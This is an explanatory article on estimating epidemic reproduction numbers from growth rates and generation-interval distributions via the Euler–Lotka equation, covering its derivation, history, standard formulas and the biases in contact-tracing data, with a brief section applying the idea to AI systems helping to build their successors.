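# Inferring a reproduction number from a growth rate and a generation interval, in epidemics and in AI research

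## Growth rate, generation interval and reproduction number

The reproduction number of an infectious disease, written R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Epidemiologists use it to judge whether an outbreak can spread and how much effort it will take to stop. They can seldom measure R directly during an outbreak, but they can measure the growth rate, written r, which is the constant proportional rate at which the number of new cases rises per day or per year. To calculate R from r, they also need the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and the moment that person infects someone else. The Euler–Lotka equation, a formula from demography, relates the three quantities. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether the same reasoning works for artificial intelligence (AI), now that AI systems help to build their successors.

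### An outbreak as a family tree

Suppose a traveller, A, brings an infection into a village on day 0. A infects B on day 3 and C on day 8. B infects D on day 7, then E and F at the same dinner on day 9. C infects G on day 11. These infections form a family tree in which B and C are A's children and D, E, F and G are A's grandchildren. Epidemiologists call the people infected by a case its offspring. The tree here omits the grandchildren's offspring.

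| Case | Infector | Day of infection | Generation interval | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unknown | 0 | unknown | 2 |
| B | A | 3 | 3 days | 3 |
| D | B | 7 | 4 days | not drawn |
| C | A | 8 | 8 days | 1 |
| E | B | 9 | 6 days | not drawn |
| F | B | 9 | 6 days | not drawn |
| G | C | 11 | 3 days | not drawn |

The last column gives R. A had two offspring, B had three and C had one, an average of 2. R is a number of people per person, so it has no unit of time. An outbreak with an R of 2 could take a week to double, or ten years.

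Each generation interval belongs to a pair of people, an infector and the person infected, so B alone accounts for three of them. The six intervals in the village run from 3 to 8 days, with a mean, T, of 5 days. Because the intervals vary, the generations overlap. D, a grandchild, caught the infection a day before C, a child, so the dates alone are not enough to sort these cases into generations.

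The dates do give the number of new cases per day. There were two new cases in days 0 to 4 and four in days 5 to 9. Seven people are far too few to fit a growth rate to, but early in a larger outbreak, the daily counts usually settle into exponential growth, multiplying by the same factor over any period of a given length. On a graph of the natural logarithm of new cases against time, exponential growth is a straight line with slope r. The doubling time, which most people find easier to picture, is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r. If cases double every 6 days, r is about 0.116 per day, and each day's count is about 12% higher than the previous day's.

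### What a health department can count

In a real outbreak, nobody has the whole transmission tree. For a new disease, such as SARS in 2003, investigators may have little more than daily counts of new cases, as Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) note in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*. People almost never know the day they were infected, as Thomas (2021) explains in *Why the generation time of COVID-19 is important*, written with the Cambridge mathematician Julia Gog. Records usually show when someone fell ill or tested positive, and investigators can rarely establish for certain who infected whom. R can be estimated directly from the biology of the disease, but *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* notes that this requires detailed knowledge of the course of an infection, which is often missing early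 in an outbreak.

The growth rate is much hardier. Suppose that only one infection in ten ever reaches the records, and that this share stays the same from week to week. The recorded counts will be a tenth of the true ones, yet they will double just as fast, and r will come out right. The same gaps would wreck a family tree. With nine cases in ten missing, most of the links between infectors and their offspring would be missing too, and a simple count of the offspring that remained would put R far too low. (If the recorded share changes, because testing expands for example, then r goes wrong as well.)

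So epidemiologists usually start from r and work back to R. For that they have to know, or assume, something about generation intervals.

### One growth rate, three reproduction numbers

Suppose an outbreak has 100 new cases on day 0, 200 on day 6 and 400 on day 12. For simplicity, assume that every generation interval has the same length. Who infected the 400 people who became cases on day 12?

The same case counts give different reproduction numbers for different generation intervals. If the interval is 12 days, the 400 people infected on day 12 caught the disease from the 100 people infected on day 0, who infected 4 others each. If it is 6 days, they caught it from the 200 people infected on day 6, who infected 2 each. If it is 3 days, they caught it from the people infected on day 9, half a doubling time after day 6. There were about 283 of those, and they infected about 1.41 people each.

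| Generation interval | Infectors of the 400 new cases on day 12 | R | Share of transmission to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 283 people infected on day 9 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 6 days | 200 people infected on day 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 days | 100 people infected on day 0 | 4 | 75% |

The third column uses the formula R = exp(rT), for which Wallinga and Lipsitch give an intuitive explanation. At growth rate r, new cases multiply by exp(rT) over T days. If all generation intervals equal T, everyone infected at the end of those T days was infected by someone who caught the disease at the start. The average number of people each case infects, R, is therefore also exp(rT). When r is positive, a longer T gives a larger R because, as Gog puts it, "if the generations are less frequent, each generation needs to do more work."

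One epidemic can grow more slowly than another and still have a larger reproduction number. For the influenza pandemic of 1918, Wallinga and Lipsitch use r = 0.20 per day, the median early growth rate in 45 American cities, which gives a doubling time of about three and a half days. With a mean generation interval of 2.85 days, taken from a study of influenza in Japanese households, the formula gives R = 1.77. In their hepatitis C example, the growth rate is only 0.096 per year, so cases take about seven years to double. But the mean generation interval is around 20 years, which gives R = 6.8. R is larger for hepatitis C because each infected person has decades to pass the virus on.

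Both values of R are upper limits. Real generation intervals vary, as they did in the village, and when cases are rising, a smaller R can produce the same growth if intervals vary. Under one common assumption about the variation, R for hepatitis C drops from 6.8 to 2.9, which is still well above the value for influenza. The Euler–Lotka equation gives the correction, which depends on the whole distribution of generation intervals.

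R is above 1 if cases are rising, exactly 1 if they are level, and below 1 if they are falling. Thomas stresses that this holds whatever the generation intervals are. It assumes, however, that every new case descends from an earlier case in the same population. Case numbers can rise for a while in a town where infected travellers keep arriving, even if each case there infects fewer than one other person on average.

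### Why R is worth the trouble

Health departments usually want R so they can work out how much transmission they have to prevent. If a measure blocks a fraction p of all transmission, someone who would have infected R people infects R(1 − p) on average. The epidemic stops growing once that number falls to 1, which happens when p reaches 1 − 1/R. The last column of the table above is calculated from this rule. Using different intervals with the same case counts, one adviser would conclude that preventing somewhat under a third of infections is enough, and another that it will take three quarters.

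The rule comes from the simplest model, in which the measure cuts everyone's transmission by the same proportion, however long ago they caught the disease. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, restate it in a form that is easier to extend. They call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and define a measure's strength as the number by which it divides R. In these terms, the epidemic stops spreading when the measure is at least as strong as the epidemic.

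Dushoff and Park use HIV as their example. A condom programme that cuts transmission by about 75% leaves a quarter of it, so its strength is 4 and it can just stop an epidemic with an R of 4. To estimate R for HIV, they start from the epidemic's growth rate in South Africa in the 1990s, 0.452 per year, which is a doubling time of about a year and a half. They then vary the share of transmission that takes place in the first months after infection. If that share is small, generation intervals are long, R is above 4, and condoms alone will not end the epidemic. If the share is larger, R falls below 4 and condoms will be enough. They offer this as an illustration and not as a detailed estimate for any country, but the difficulty it shows is realistic. The growth rate was known, yet the conclusion about the programme still depended on the timing of transmission.

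Errors in the interval also matter when an epidemic is shrinking. Gog considers the case where the true interval is shorter than epidemiologists assume, which puts the true R closer to 1 than their estimate. They therefore overestimate how hard the epidemic is to control while cases are rising, and how safe it is to lift restrictions while cases are falling. For instance, if cases halve every 6 days, an assumed interval of 6 days gives an R of 0.5. If the interval is really 3 days, R is about 0.71, and a much smaller rise in transmission would make the epidemic grow again.

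Dushoff and Park think that their field has relied too heavily on R. For some measures, r is more convenient. A programme that finds and isolates infected people at a constant rate, starting from the moment of infection, stops the epidemic if that rate is at least r. With a doubling time of 6 days, the required rate is about 0.116 per day, or roughly one in nine of the infected people still circulating each day. Isolation then removes as many people each day as growth would have added, and nobody needs to know the generation interval to calculate the rate. Real programmes fall far short of this, since people rarely seek a test on the day they are infected. For a measure that cuts all contacts in the same proportion, such as a lockdown, R remains the natural scale. A complete calculation gives the same answer with either approach, but the choice affects which uncertain facts matter along the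 way.

### The same question about AI

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In this feedback loop, a better model speeds up the work on the next one, which can then speed up the work on the one after that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and its researchers believed that AI itself was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Writers on the subject have borrowed terms from epidemics and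 nuclear chain reactions. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the loop, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number" that is above 1 when improvements amplify themselves from one development cycle to the next. The pace of progress is what outsiders can hope to observe, and they might try to infer the reproduction number from it, as an epidemiologist would. However, an AI company has no cases infecting one another, and it is far from obvious what would count as one offspring. Burtsev also warns that more computing power or human effort can produce fast progress while the reproduction number is below 1, and that a loop which has passed 1 may at first grow too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary acceleration.

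## How the Euler–Lotka equation turns a growth rate into a reproduction number

The formula R = exp(rT) is exact only if every generation interval has the same length. When intervals vary, today's new cases caught the disease from people infected on many different days, so finding R requires adding up the contributions of all those days. The Euler–Lotka equation does this for an exponentially growing epidemic.

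Suppose the outbreak with 100 new cases on day 0, 200 on day 6 and 400 on day 12 has generation intervals that vary like the six in the village. Two of those lasted 3 days, one lasted 4, two lasted 6 and one lasted 8. On average, a case has two sixths of its offspring 3 days after its own infection, one sixth after 4 days, and so on. The growth rate gives the number of new cases on each of the earlier days.

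| Generation interval | Share of offspring | New cases that many days before day 12 | Share × cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2/6 | 283 | 94 |
| 4 days | 1/6 | 252 | 42 |
| 6 days | 2/6 | 200 | 67 |
| 8 days | 1/6 | 159 | 26 |

If every case had exactly one offspring, the number of new cases on day 12 would be the sum of the last column, about 229. There were 400, so each case had 400/229 offspring on average, which makes R about 1.74. The equal-interval formula, using the mean interval of 5 days, gives 1.78.

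### Deriving the equation

The general equation replaces the four rows of the table with a continuous range of times. Let i(t) be the number of new cases per day at time t. Let n(τ) be the rate at which an average case infects others at time τ after its own infection, counting those who have already recovered or died as infecting nobody. Epidemiologists call n(τ) the infection kernel. The people who caught the disease τ days ago number i(t − τ), and each of them is now producing new cases at the rate n(τ). Adding up over all values of τ gives today's new cases:

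i(t) = ∫ i(t − τ) n(τ) dτ

This is the renewal equation, and its integral, like the others below, runs from zero to infinity. It only counts infections, and it holds whether or not the epidemic is growing steadily.

The next step assumes that new cases are growing exponentially at rate r, so that i(t − τ) = i(t) exp(−rτ). Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, explain why an exponential curve is the natural one to try: shifting it in time has the same effect as multiplying it by a constant. After the substitution, i(t) appears on both sides:

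i(t) = i(t) ∫ exp(−rτ) n(τ) dτ

Dividing by i(t) leaves

1 = ∫ exp(−rτ) n(τ) dτ

The number of cases has dropped out, so it does no harm if the records miss a constant share of them.

The last step separates how many people a case infects from when it infects them. The total area under the kernel is R, the average number of offspring. Dividing the kernel by R turns it into a probability distribution with an area of 1, which is the generation-interval distribution g(τ). So n(τ) = R g(τ), and the equation becomes

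1/R = ∫ g(τ) exp(−rτ) dτ

The factor exp(−rτ) is the number of new cases τ days ago as a fraction of today's number. In the table, it is 283/400, or 0.71, for an interval of 3 days. The right-hand side is the average of this fraction over all generation intervals, and R is 1 divided by that average.

The moment generating function of a random quantity τ, written M(z), is the average of exp(zτ). Setting z to −r gives the compact form that Wallinga and Lipsitch use, R = 1/M(−r). Textbooks list M(z) for the common distributions, so an epidemiologist who picks one can look up the formula for R.

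*The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) describes the problem as reconciling two clocks, one that counts generations and one that measures physical time. R measures growth per generation, and r measures growth per unit of physical time. The clocks diverge when generations overlap, but the conversion between them becomes fixed once the population has been growing for long enough.

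### What the growth rate settles by itself

The equation also shows why R is above 1 exactly when cases are rising, whatever the generation intervals are. If cases are rising, r is positive, so exp(−rτ) is less than 1 for every interval. The average is then less than 1, and R is greater than 1. If r is zero, exp(−rτ) equals 1 for every interval, so the average and R are both 1. If r is negative, the inequalities reverse and R is less than 1.

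The interval distribution therefore determines only how far R is from 1. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* notes that the size of R depends strongly on the form of the distribution that the epidemiologist assumes. If someone derives an R of 1.3 from rising case counts, the rising counts had already shown that R exceeds 1. The calculation adds the estimate that R is 0.3 above 1, which is only as reliable as the data on intervals.

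### From population growth to epidemics

The equation began as a way of studying human populations. In 1760 the mathematician Leonhard Euler, in *General Researches on the Mortality and the Multiplication of the Human Race*, supposed that the number of births in a province multiplies by the same ratio every year. If that ratio is λ, the group born k years ago was smaller at birth than this year's by a factor of λᵏ, and only some of its members are still alive. Euler added up the survivors from all the earlier years to get the ratio of the whole population to the year's births. A few pages earlier he had used the same kind of sum to price annuities, discounting each future payment for the interest that would build up before it fell due.

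Euler's equation has no generation interval because he measured fertility as a single ratio of births to the whole population, ignoring the parents' ages. In *Euler and the geometric growth of populations (1748–1761)*, Bacaër (2011) therefore calls Euler's article a forerunner of the modern theory.

The physical chemist and statistician Alfred Lotka developed that theory from 1907 onwards. According to Véron's *Alfred J. Lotka and the Mathematics of Population*, Lotka and the mathematician F. R. Sharpe showed in 1911 that a population with constant birth and death rates at each age has a stable age distribution, to which it returns after a disturbance. In such a population, an equation of the form above links the growth rate to the ages at which women have daughters.

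Lotka and Louis Dublin applied the equation to white women in the United States in a 1925 article, which Lotka's *Demografia matematica* (1973) reprints in Spanish. At the birth and death rates of 1920, a newborn girl would have 1.168 daughters on average, and the mean age of mothers at a daughter's birth was about 28.5 years. Those figures imply a growth rate of 5.47 per thousand per year, which would double the population in about 127 years. Yet in 1920 births exceeded deaths by 10.99 per thousand, about twice as much, because immigration and a long decline in the birth rate had left the country with an unusually large share of women of childbearing age. Lotka and Dublin regarded the lower figure as the true rate of natural increase, since the higher one could not last.

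Demographers used the equation to calculate r from birth and survival rates. In an epidemic, r is usually known and R is not, so Wallinga and Lipsitch rewrote the equation to calculate R from r. Epidemiologists already had several formulas for this conversion, but the formulas could give very different results, and it was unclear which of them suited a new disease. Wallinga and Lipsitch showed that they were all the same equation with different assumptions about g.

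### Formulas for particular distributions

The simplest epidemic models sort people into those who are susceptible, infectious or recovered, and modellers call them SIR models after the initials. An infectious person infects others at a constant rate and recovers at a constant rate b. Generation intervals then have an exponential distribution with mean T = 1/b, and the Euler–Lotka equation gives

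R = 1 + rT

We can check this without the integral. If an infectious person infects c people per day, the number of infectious people grows at the rate r = c − b. The average infectious period is 1/b days, so R = c/b = 1 + r/b.

An exponential distribution makes very short intervals the most common ones, as though people were at their most infectious from the first moment. For many diseases that is unrealistic. SEIR models add a latent stage (the E stands for "exposed"), during which someone has the infection but cannot yet pass it on. If people leave the latent stage at rate b1 and the infectious stage at rate b2, the mean generation interval is 1/b1 + 1/b2, and

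R = (1 + r/b1)(1 + r/b2)

R has one factor for each stage because the moment generating function of a sum of independent durations is the product of their separate functions. Splitting the interval into m such stages of equal average length gives R = (1 + rT/m)^m, which is also the formula for compound interest paid in m instalments. As m increases, the total interval varies less and R approaches exp(rT).

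The gamma distribution covers this whole range, including the cases in between that do not correspond to a whole number of stages. It has two parameters, the mean T and the dispersion κ, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. The formula is

R = (1 + κrT)^(1/κ)

Setting κ to 1 gives the exponential case, and letting κ shrink towards zero gives the case where all intervals are equal. An epidemiologist can use this formula with only the mean and variance of the intervals, without knowing the exact shape of their distribution. *A practical generation-interval-based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* tested it on examples based on Ebola, rabies and measles and found that it was often accurate enough.

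The gamma formula is still in everyday use. *Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics with Population-Weighted Spatial Inference for Wastewater-Based Epidemiology* (2026) applies it to weekly growth rates that the model infers from virus levels in sewage. The formula only works if r is above −1/(κT), which matters when an epidemic is falling. In the SIR model that limit is −b, because new cases cannot decline faster than infectious people recover, even if people almost stop infecting one another.

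If intervals cluster symmetrically around their mean with standard deviation σ, a normal distribution may describe them well enough, and then

R = exp(rT − r²σ²/2)

Lotka and Dublin used an equivalent formula, but derived it by dropping the small terms of a series. Their equation for r was 22.85r² − 28.45r + 0.1550 = 0, where 28.45 is the mean age of the mothers, 22.85 is half the variance and 0.1550 is the natural logarithm of 1.168. When they put their answer back into the full integral, which should equal 1, they got 1.0002.

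The formula for normally distributed intervals becomes unreliable when intervals vary widely, partly because the distribution then assigns substantial probability to negative intervals, in which people infect others before catching the disease. At high growth rates, the r² term also grows faster than the other term, so R falls as growth speeds up, which is impossible when all intervals are positive.

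If σ is zero, then R = exp(rT). Modellers still use this formula, in which the mean generation interval T is the only information about the interval's distribution. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, for example, uses it to relate growth rates to reproduction numbers for two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands.

### Why equal intervals give the largest R

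For a given growth rate and mean interval, exp(rT) is the upper limit for R because a growing epidemic has more recent cases than old ones. In the outbreak that doubles every 6 days, if all intervals last 6 days, the 400 new cases on day 12 have 200 possible infectors, so R is 2. If half the intervals last 3 days and half last 9, the mean is still 6. There were 283 new cases 3 days earlier and 141 new cases 9 days earlier, an average of 212 possible infectors. The average is above 200 because the first count is 83 higher than 200 and the second is only 59 lower. R is therefore 400/212, or about 1.89, instead of 2.

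The general proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which concerns the averages of curves that bend upwards. Plot exp(−rτ) against τ. The curve bends upwards, so it never goes below the straight line that touches it at τ = T:

exp(−rτ) ≥ exp(−rT) − r exp(−rT)(τ − T)

Now average both sides over the generation-interval distribution. The left side becomes M(−r). On the right, the average of τ − T is zero, because T is the mean of τ, and only the first term survives:

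M(−r) ≥ exp(−rT)

Because R = 1/M(−r), R is at most exp(rT). When r is not zero, R equals exp(rT) only if all intervals have the same length.

The proof also works for negative r. When cases are falling, exp(rT) is below 1 and the true R is lower still, so an epidemiologist who ignores the variation will think the epidemic is closer to growing again than it is.

There is no equally useful lower bound. If nearly all transmission of a disease happened within hours of infection and the rest after many decades, the mean interval could be long even though the late infections contributed very little to growth, and R could be barely above 1. A growth rate and a mean interval therefore only narrow R to the range from 1 to exp(rT).

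The width of that range depends on rT, the amount of growth in one average generation. For American women in 1920, rT was only about 0.155, so the exponential and equal-interval formulas give similar reproduction numbers, 1.155 and 1.168. The choice of formula matters much more when a population doubles several times within a generation.

### Hepatitis C and the influenza of 1918

Hepatitis C is a case of this kind. Wallinga and Lipsitch use a growth rate of 0.096 per year and a mean interval of 20 years, so rT is 1.92. (One line of their paper prints the growth rate as 0.96, but their calculations use 0.096.) Replacing equal intervals with exponential ones, for which R is 1 + rT, lowers R from 6.8 to 2.9 and the share of infections that must be prevented from 85% to 66%.

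For influenza, rT is only 0.57, and the data on intervals are better. The Japanese household study gives a standard deviation of 0.93 days as well as a mean, after Wallinga and Lipsitch left out people who fell ill at the same time as the first patient and those who had probably caught the disease from someone else. (The study timed symptoms and not infections, a substitution that can itself bias R.)

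The table compares the formulas. The gamma and normal estimates for influenza use the same mean and standard deviation, and the SEIR figure for hepatitis C assumes that the two stages are equally long.

| Assumed generation intervals | Formula for R | Influenza, 1918 | Hepatitis C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (SIR) | 1 + rT | 1.57 | 2.9 |
| Latent and infectious stages (SEIR) | (1 + r/b1)(1 + r/b2) | 1.65 | 3.8 |
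| Gamma | (1 + κrT)^(1/κ) | 1.74 | 2.9 to 6.8, as κ goes from 1 to 0 |
| Normal | exp(rT − r²σ²/2) | 1.74 | σ not known |
| All equal | exp(rT) | 1.77 | 6.8 |

Wallinga and Lipsitch also tried a model with one latent and two infectious stages, which gave 1.66. Finally, they averaged exp(−rτ) directly over a histogram of the observed intervals, much as in the village calculation. This gave 1.73, which they consider perhaps the most accurate estimate. The SIR and SEIR models give lower estimates because they assume too much variation in the generation interval. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2.85 days also has a standard deviation of 2.85 days, about three times the standard deviation observed in the households.

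Even so, the lowest and highest estimates for influenza imply stopping 36% and 43% of transmission, a much smaller disagreement than for hepatitis C. Wallinga and Lipsitch give a rule for predicting when the equal-interval formula will be accurate enough. Dividing the normal formula by the equal-interval formula gives exp(−r²σ²/2), which is R as a fraction of its upper bound. This fraction stays above 95% when σ is less than 46% of the doubling time. Influenza cases doubled about every 3.5 days in 1918, so the limit is 1.6 days, well above the observed σ of 0.93 days. For hepatitis C, with a doubling time of about 7 years, the limit is a little over 3 years, so intervals that average 20 years would have to vary remarkably little to meet it.

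### What the equation assumes

The derivation assumed steady exponential growth, which requires enough cases for chance to average out, but not so many that the outbreak is running short of people to infect. Diekmann and colleagues set aside the earliest phase, when an infection with an R above 1 can still die out by chance. Between these extremes, exponential growth is often a fair approximation over a short period, though *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* warns against applying it across a drastic change in policy. When growth is unsteady, epidemiologists can go back to the renewal equation and divide today's new cases by a weighted sum of the actual counts on earlier days. They still need g, but they now need the whole case history instead of a single growth rate.

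The infection kernel must also stay the same while r is measured. If generation intervals shorten during that time, for example, there is no single g to put into the equation. Differences between people matter less, as long as the mix of people among new cases stays constant. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* extends the equation to a population of several groups, where the link between r and R depends on who meets whom and on each group's generation intervals.

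The Euler–Lotka equation also requires a settled age structure, where "age" means the time since infection. With a doubling time of 6 days, half of all the people ever infected should have caught the disease in the past 6 days, a quarter in the 6 days before that, and so on. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* describes the time since infection as settling into an exponential distribution with parameter r. If an outbreak begins with fifty guests catching the disease at one wedding, their infections all have the same age. New cases then come in waves, roughly one per generation, and a growth rate measured during the upswing of a wave will be too high.

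Lotka proved that such waves fade and that the population then approaches its stable composition, as Tuljapurkar explains in *Renewal Theory and the Stable Population Model*. The waves fade because the intervals vary, which makes the generations overlap. If all intervals were exactly equal, the waves would never fade, so exp(rT) strictly applies only to an epidemic whose cases were spread smoothly over time from the start.

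The American figures for 1920 show how large an error an age structure that has not stabilized can cause. Using the observed natural increase of 10.99 per thousand as r and a generation of 28.3 years gives exp(0.311), or about 1.37 daughters per woman. The true figure, calculated from birth and death records, was 1.168.

Every new case must also descend from an earlier case in the same population. Euler had already advised choosing a province where newborns stay and strangers do not settle. Counting imported cases as infections caused by local people makes the estimate of R too high.

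Finally, R and T are averages over individuals, so they require distinct individuals, each with a definite start and a definite parent. Infections mostly meet this condition, since a person normally catches a disease from one other person at one moment. Human births are more awkward because every child has two parents. Lotka avoided counting children twice by following only mothers and daughters. For the United States in 1920, he found 1.168 daughters per woman and a generation of about 28 years. When he followed fathers and sons instead, he found about 1.23 sons per man and a generation of about 33 years. The results differ because he traced descent through different parents.

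## Which generation interval to measure, and how the data mislead

The distribution g in the Euler–Lotka equation describes when infected people infect others under constant conditions. To measure it, an investigator would follow everyone who caught the disease on one day until they could no longer pass it on, and record the time to each infection they caused. Throughout, people's behaviour would have to stay the same and the supply of susceptible people could not shrink. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, call g the intrinsic distribution, and call the intervals between actual infections in an epidemic realised intervals.

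Each interval should count once in the mean, so people who infect many others contribute more. In the village, A's intervals average 5.5 days, B's 5.3 and C's 3. The mean of all six intervals is 5 days, which is the T to use in the formulas. Averaging the three people's averages would instead give 4.6 days.

Investigators can rarely run such a study during a new outbreak, so they use intervals that are easier to collect. Most of these make R look too small.

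### Tracing back from new cases

Contact tracers usually start with a new case and look for the infector. Champredon and Dushoff call the intervals found this way backward intervals. The tracer's starting point doesn't change the time between two infections, but it affects which intervals end up in the sample. In a growing epidemic, recent cases outnumber old ones, so a new case is more likely to have an infector who was infected recently.

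The outbreak that doubles every 6 days, with intervals that vary like those in the village, shows the effect.

| Generation interval | Share when following infectors forward | Share when tracing back from new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33% | 41% |
| 4 days | 17% | 18% |
| 6 days | 33% | 29% |
| 8 days | 17% | 12% |

The mean backward interval is 4.63 days, not 5. Putting the backward shares into the Euler–Lotka equation gives an R of 1.68 instead of the correct 1.74.

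In general, weighting the infection kernel by the relative number of earlier cases, exp(−rτ), gives the density of backward intervals:

R g(τ) exp(−rτ)

The Euler–Lotka equation guarantees that this density has an area of 1.

The bias can be much larger than in the village. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, work it out for the SIR model, in which people infect others at rate c and recover at rate b, so that r = c − b and R = c/b. The intrinsic density is b exp(−bτ), and the backward density is

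(c/b) × b exp(−bτ) × exp(−(c − b)τ) = c exp(−cτ)

The mean backward interval is 1/c instead of 1/b, so it is too short by a factor of R. If a modeller knows R and uses the backward intervals to calculate the growth rate, the SIR formula gives c(R − 1). Since c = Rb, this is R times the true growth rate, r = b(R − 1). For R between 1.5 and 2, the modeller overestimates growth by 50% to 100%.

A modeller who estimates R from r gets 1 + r/c, which equals 2 − 1/R, where R is the true value. The estimate is 1.5 when the true R is 2 and only 1.9 when it is 10. No epidemic of this kind can produce an estimate above 2.

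Pooling all the infector–infectee pairs found so far causes the same problem, even if nobody traces backwards. Someone who caught the disease three days ago can't yet have produced an eight-day interval. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* shows that, during exponential growth, the pooled intervals have the same distribution as the backward ones.

When an epidemic is shrinking, people infected longer ago are relatively numerous among infectors, so backward intervals are too long. In an epidemic that Champredon and Dushoff simulated, the mean backward interval rose from near zero at the start to well above the constant intrinsic mean of 8.3 days by the end. Because r is negative in a shrinking epidemic, intervals that are too long also make the estimate of R too small.

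An investigator who knows that the intervals are backward can correct them. Multiplying the backward density by exp(rτ) gives R g(τ). Since the area under g is 1, R is the average of exp(rτ) over the backward intervals. For the SIR model this becomes R = 1/(1 − r × mean backward interval). *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* (Kollepara, Poletto and Miller, 2026) also derives this formula for some populations with fixed contacts.

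*Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* tested a correction of this type on 100 simulated epidemics with Ebola-like timing. Without correction, the first 1,000 intervals gave values of R that were far too low. Reweighting the intervals by exp(rτ) produced estimates that agreed, on average, with a direct count of the infections caused by the first 75 cases. These estimates varied considerably between simulations, because the correction gives the greatest weight to the longest intervals, and small errors in r change those weights.

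### Using symptoms in place of infections

Because tracers seldom know when people caught the disease, it is common practice, as *Nonparametric serial interval estimation with uniform mixtures* notes, to replace the generation interval with the serial interval, the time from the infector's first symptoms to those of the person infected. The two are related by

serial interval = generation interval + infectee's incubation period − infector's incubation period

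where the incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms. If both people's incubation periods have the same mean, they cancel on average, and the mean serial interval equals the mean generation interval. The variation does not cancel. Suppose an infector falls ill 5 days after infection, having infected two people on day 4. If one of them has an incubation period of 3 days and the other of 10, the serial intervals are 2 and 9 days, although both generation intervals are 4 days. A serial interval can even be negative, when the infectee falls ill first.

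As the previous section showed, assuming too much variation makes R too small. Britton and Scalia Tomba calculated the size of this error for an Ebola-like disease with an R of 1.7. If the standard deviation of the serial intervals is 20% larger than that of the generation intervals, R comes out 1.8% too low. If the standard deviation is twice as large, R comes out 9.6% too low. There is no error if people become infectious exactly when their symptoms start and the length of their incubation period does not affect how soon afterwards they infect others. Both conditions are nearly true for Ebola.

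Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* that this bias is odd, because serial intervals and generation intervals should give the same R. New infections follow a renewal equation with generation intervals, and new illnesses should follow one with serial intervals. Infections and illnesses grow at the same rate r and arise from the same chains of transmission.

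Serial intervals give the same R as generation intervals, provided that they come from infectors who fell ill at the same time. In a growing epidemic, the people who fall ill today mostly caught the disease recently, so their incubation periods are shorter than average. The formula above subtracts the infector's incubation period, so the serial intervals are longer. Their longer mean raises R by exactly as much as their wider spread lowers it.

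The cancellation is easy to check if the incubation period, I, has no influence on when a person infects others. The average of exp(−rτ) over serial intervals is then a product of three averages:

(average of exp(−rτ) over generation intervals) × (average of exp(−rI) over infectees) × (average of exp(rI) over infectors)

Among infectors who fall ill on the same day, an incubation period of length I is less common than usual by a factor proportional to exp(−rI). That makes the average of exp(rI) over infectors exactly 1 divided by the average of exp(−rI) over infectees. These two averages therefore multiply to 1, leaving only the average over generation intervals, 1/R. Park and colleagues prove that this result also holds when incubation periods and generation intervals are correlated. If infectors and infectees had the same distribution of incubation periods, the product would be more than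 1 and the estimate of R would be too low. With a standard deviation of 2.4 days, which Park and colleagues use for COVID-19, and a doubling time of 6 days, the product would be about 1.08 and the estimate about 7% too low.

They therefore advise grouping pairs by the date the infector fell ill and using only infectors from the phase of exponential growth. The effect can be far larger than 7%, because serial intervals pooled over a whole outbreak include some from after growth had slowed and control measures had begun. In one set of Chinese COVID-19 data, pooling gave an R of 1.32, while the early infectors alone gave 2.6 or 3.4, depending on the assumed doubling time.

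When even symptom dates are missing, investigators can use the dates on which cases were reported. In *Inferring Diagnostic Serial Intervals to Understand COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics*, the intervals between report dates were shorter on average than the serial intervals, because infectors took longer to be reported after falling ill than the people they infected did.

### Several possible infectors, and the Ebola figures

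A traced case may have met several infectious people, any of whom could be the infector. Choosing the earliest contact makes the estimated incubation periods too long on average, and choosing the latest makes them too short. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that keeping only the cases with a single possible infector also biases the estimates, because someone with a long incubation period has more time to meet a second infectious person before falling ill. The cases that remain therefore tend to have short incubation periods.

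In data from the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, only about a quarter of traced cases had a single possible infector. The mean incubation period was 11.4 days. Britton and Scalia Tomba calculate that if each contact had a 50% chance of transmitting the disease, the mean incubation period among single-infector cases would be about 8.1 days, and the mean generation interval would be 12 days instead of 15.3. They propose a method that uses all the recorded contacts and weights each one by the probability that it was the source. In simulations, the method recovered the true incubation period as long as they assumed the right shape for the distribution.

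They also estimated how large the errors could be for an outbreak like this one, with a true R of 1.7 and cases doubling about every 18 days.

| Source of error | Error in R, if r is correct | Error in r, if R is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing back from new cases | −8% | +19% |
| Serial intervals in place of generation intervals | about 0 | about 0 |
| Using only cases with one possible infector | −12% | +36% |
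| All three | −20% | +62% |

The bottom row is a calculation that assumes the errors act independently. If a health department estimated R at 1.36 instead of the true 1.7, it would aim to prevent 26% of infections when it needed to prevent 41%.

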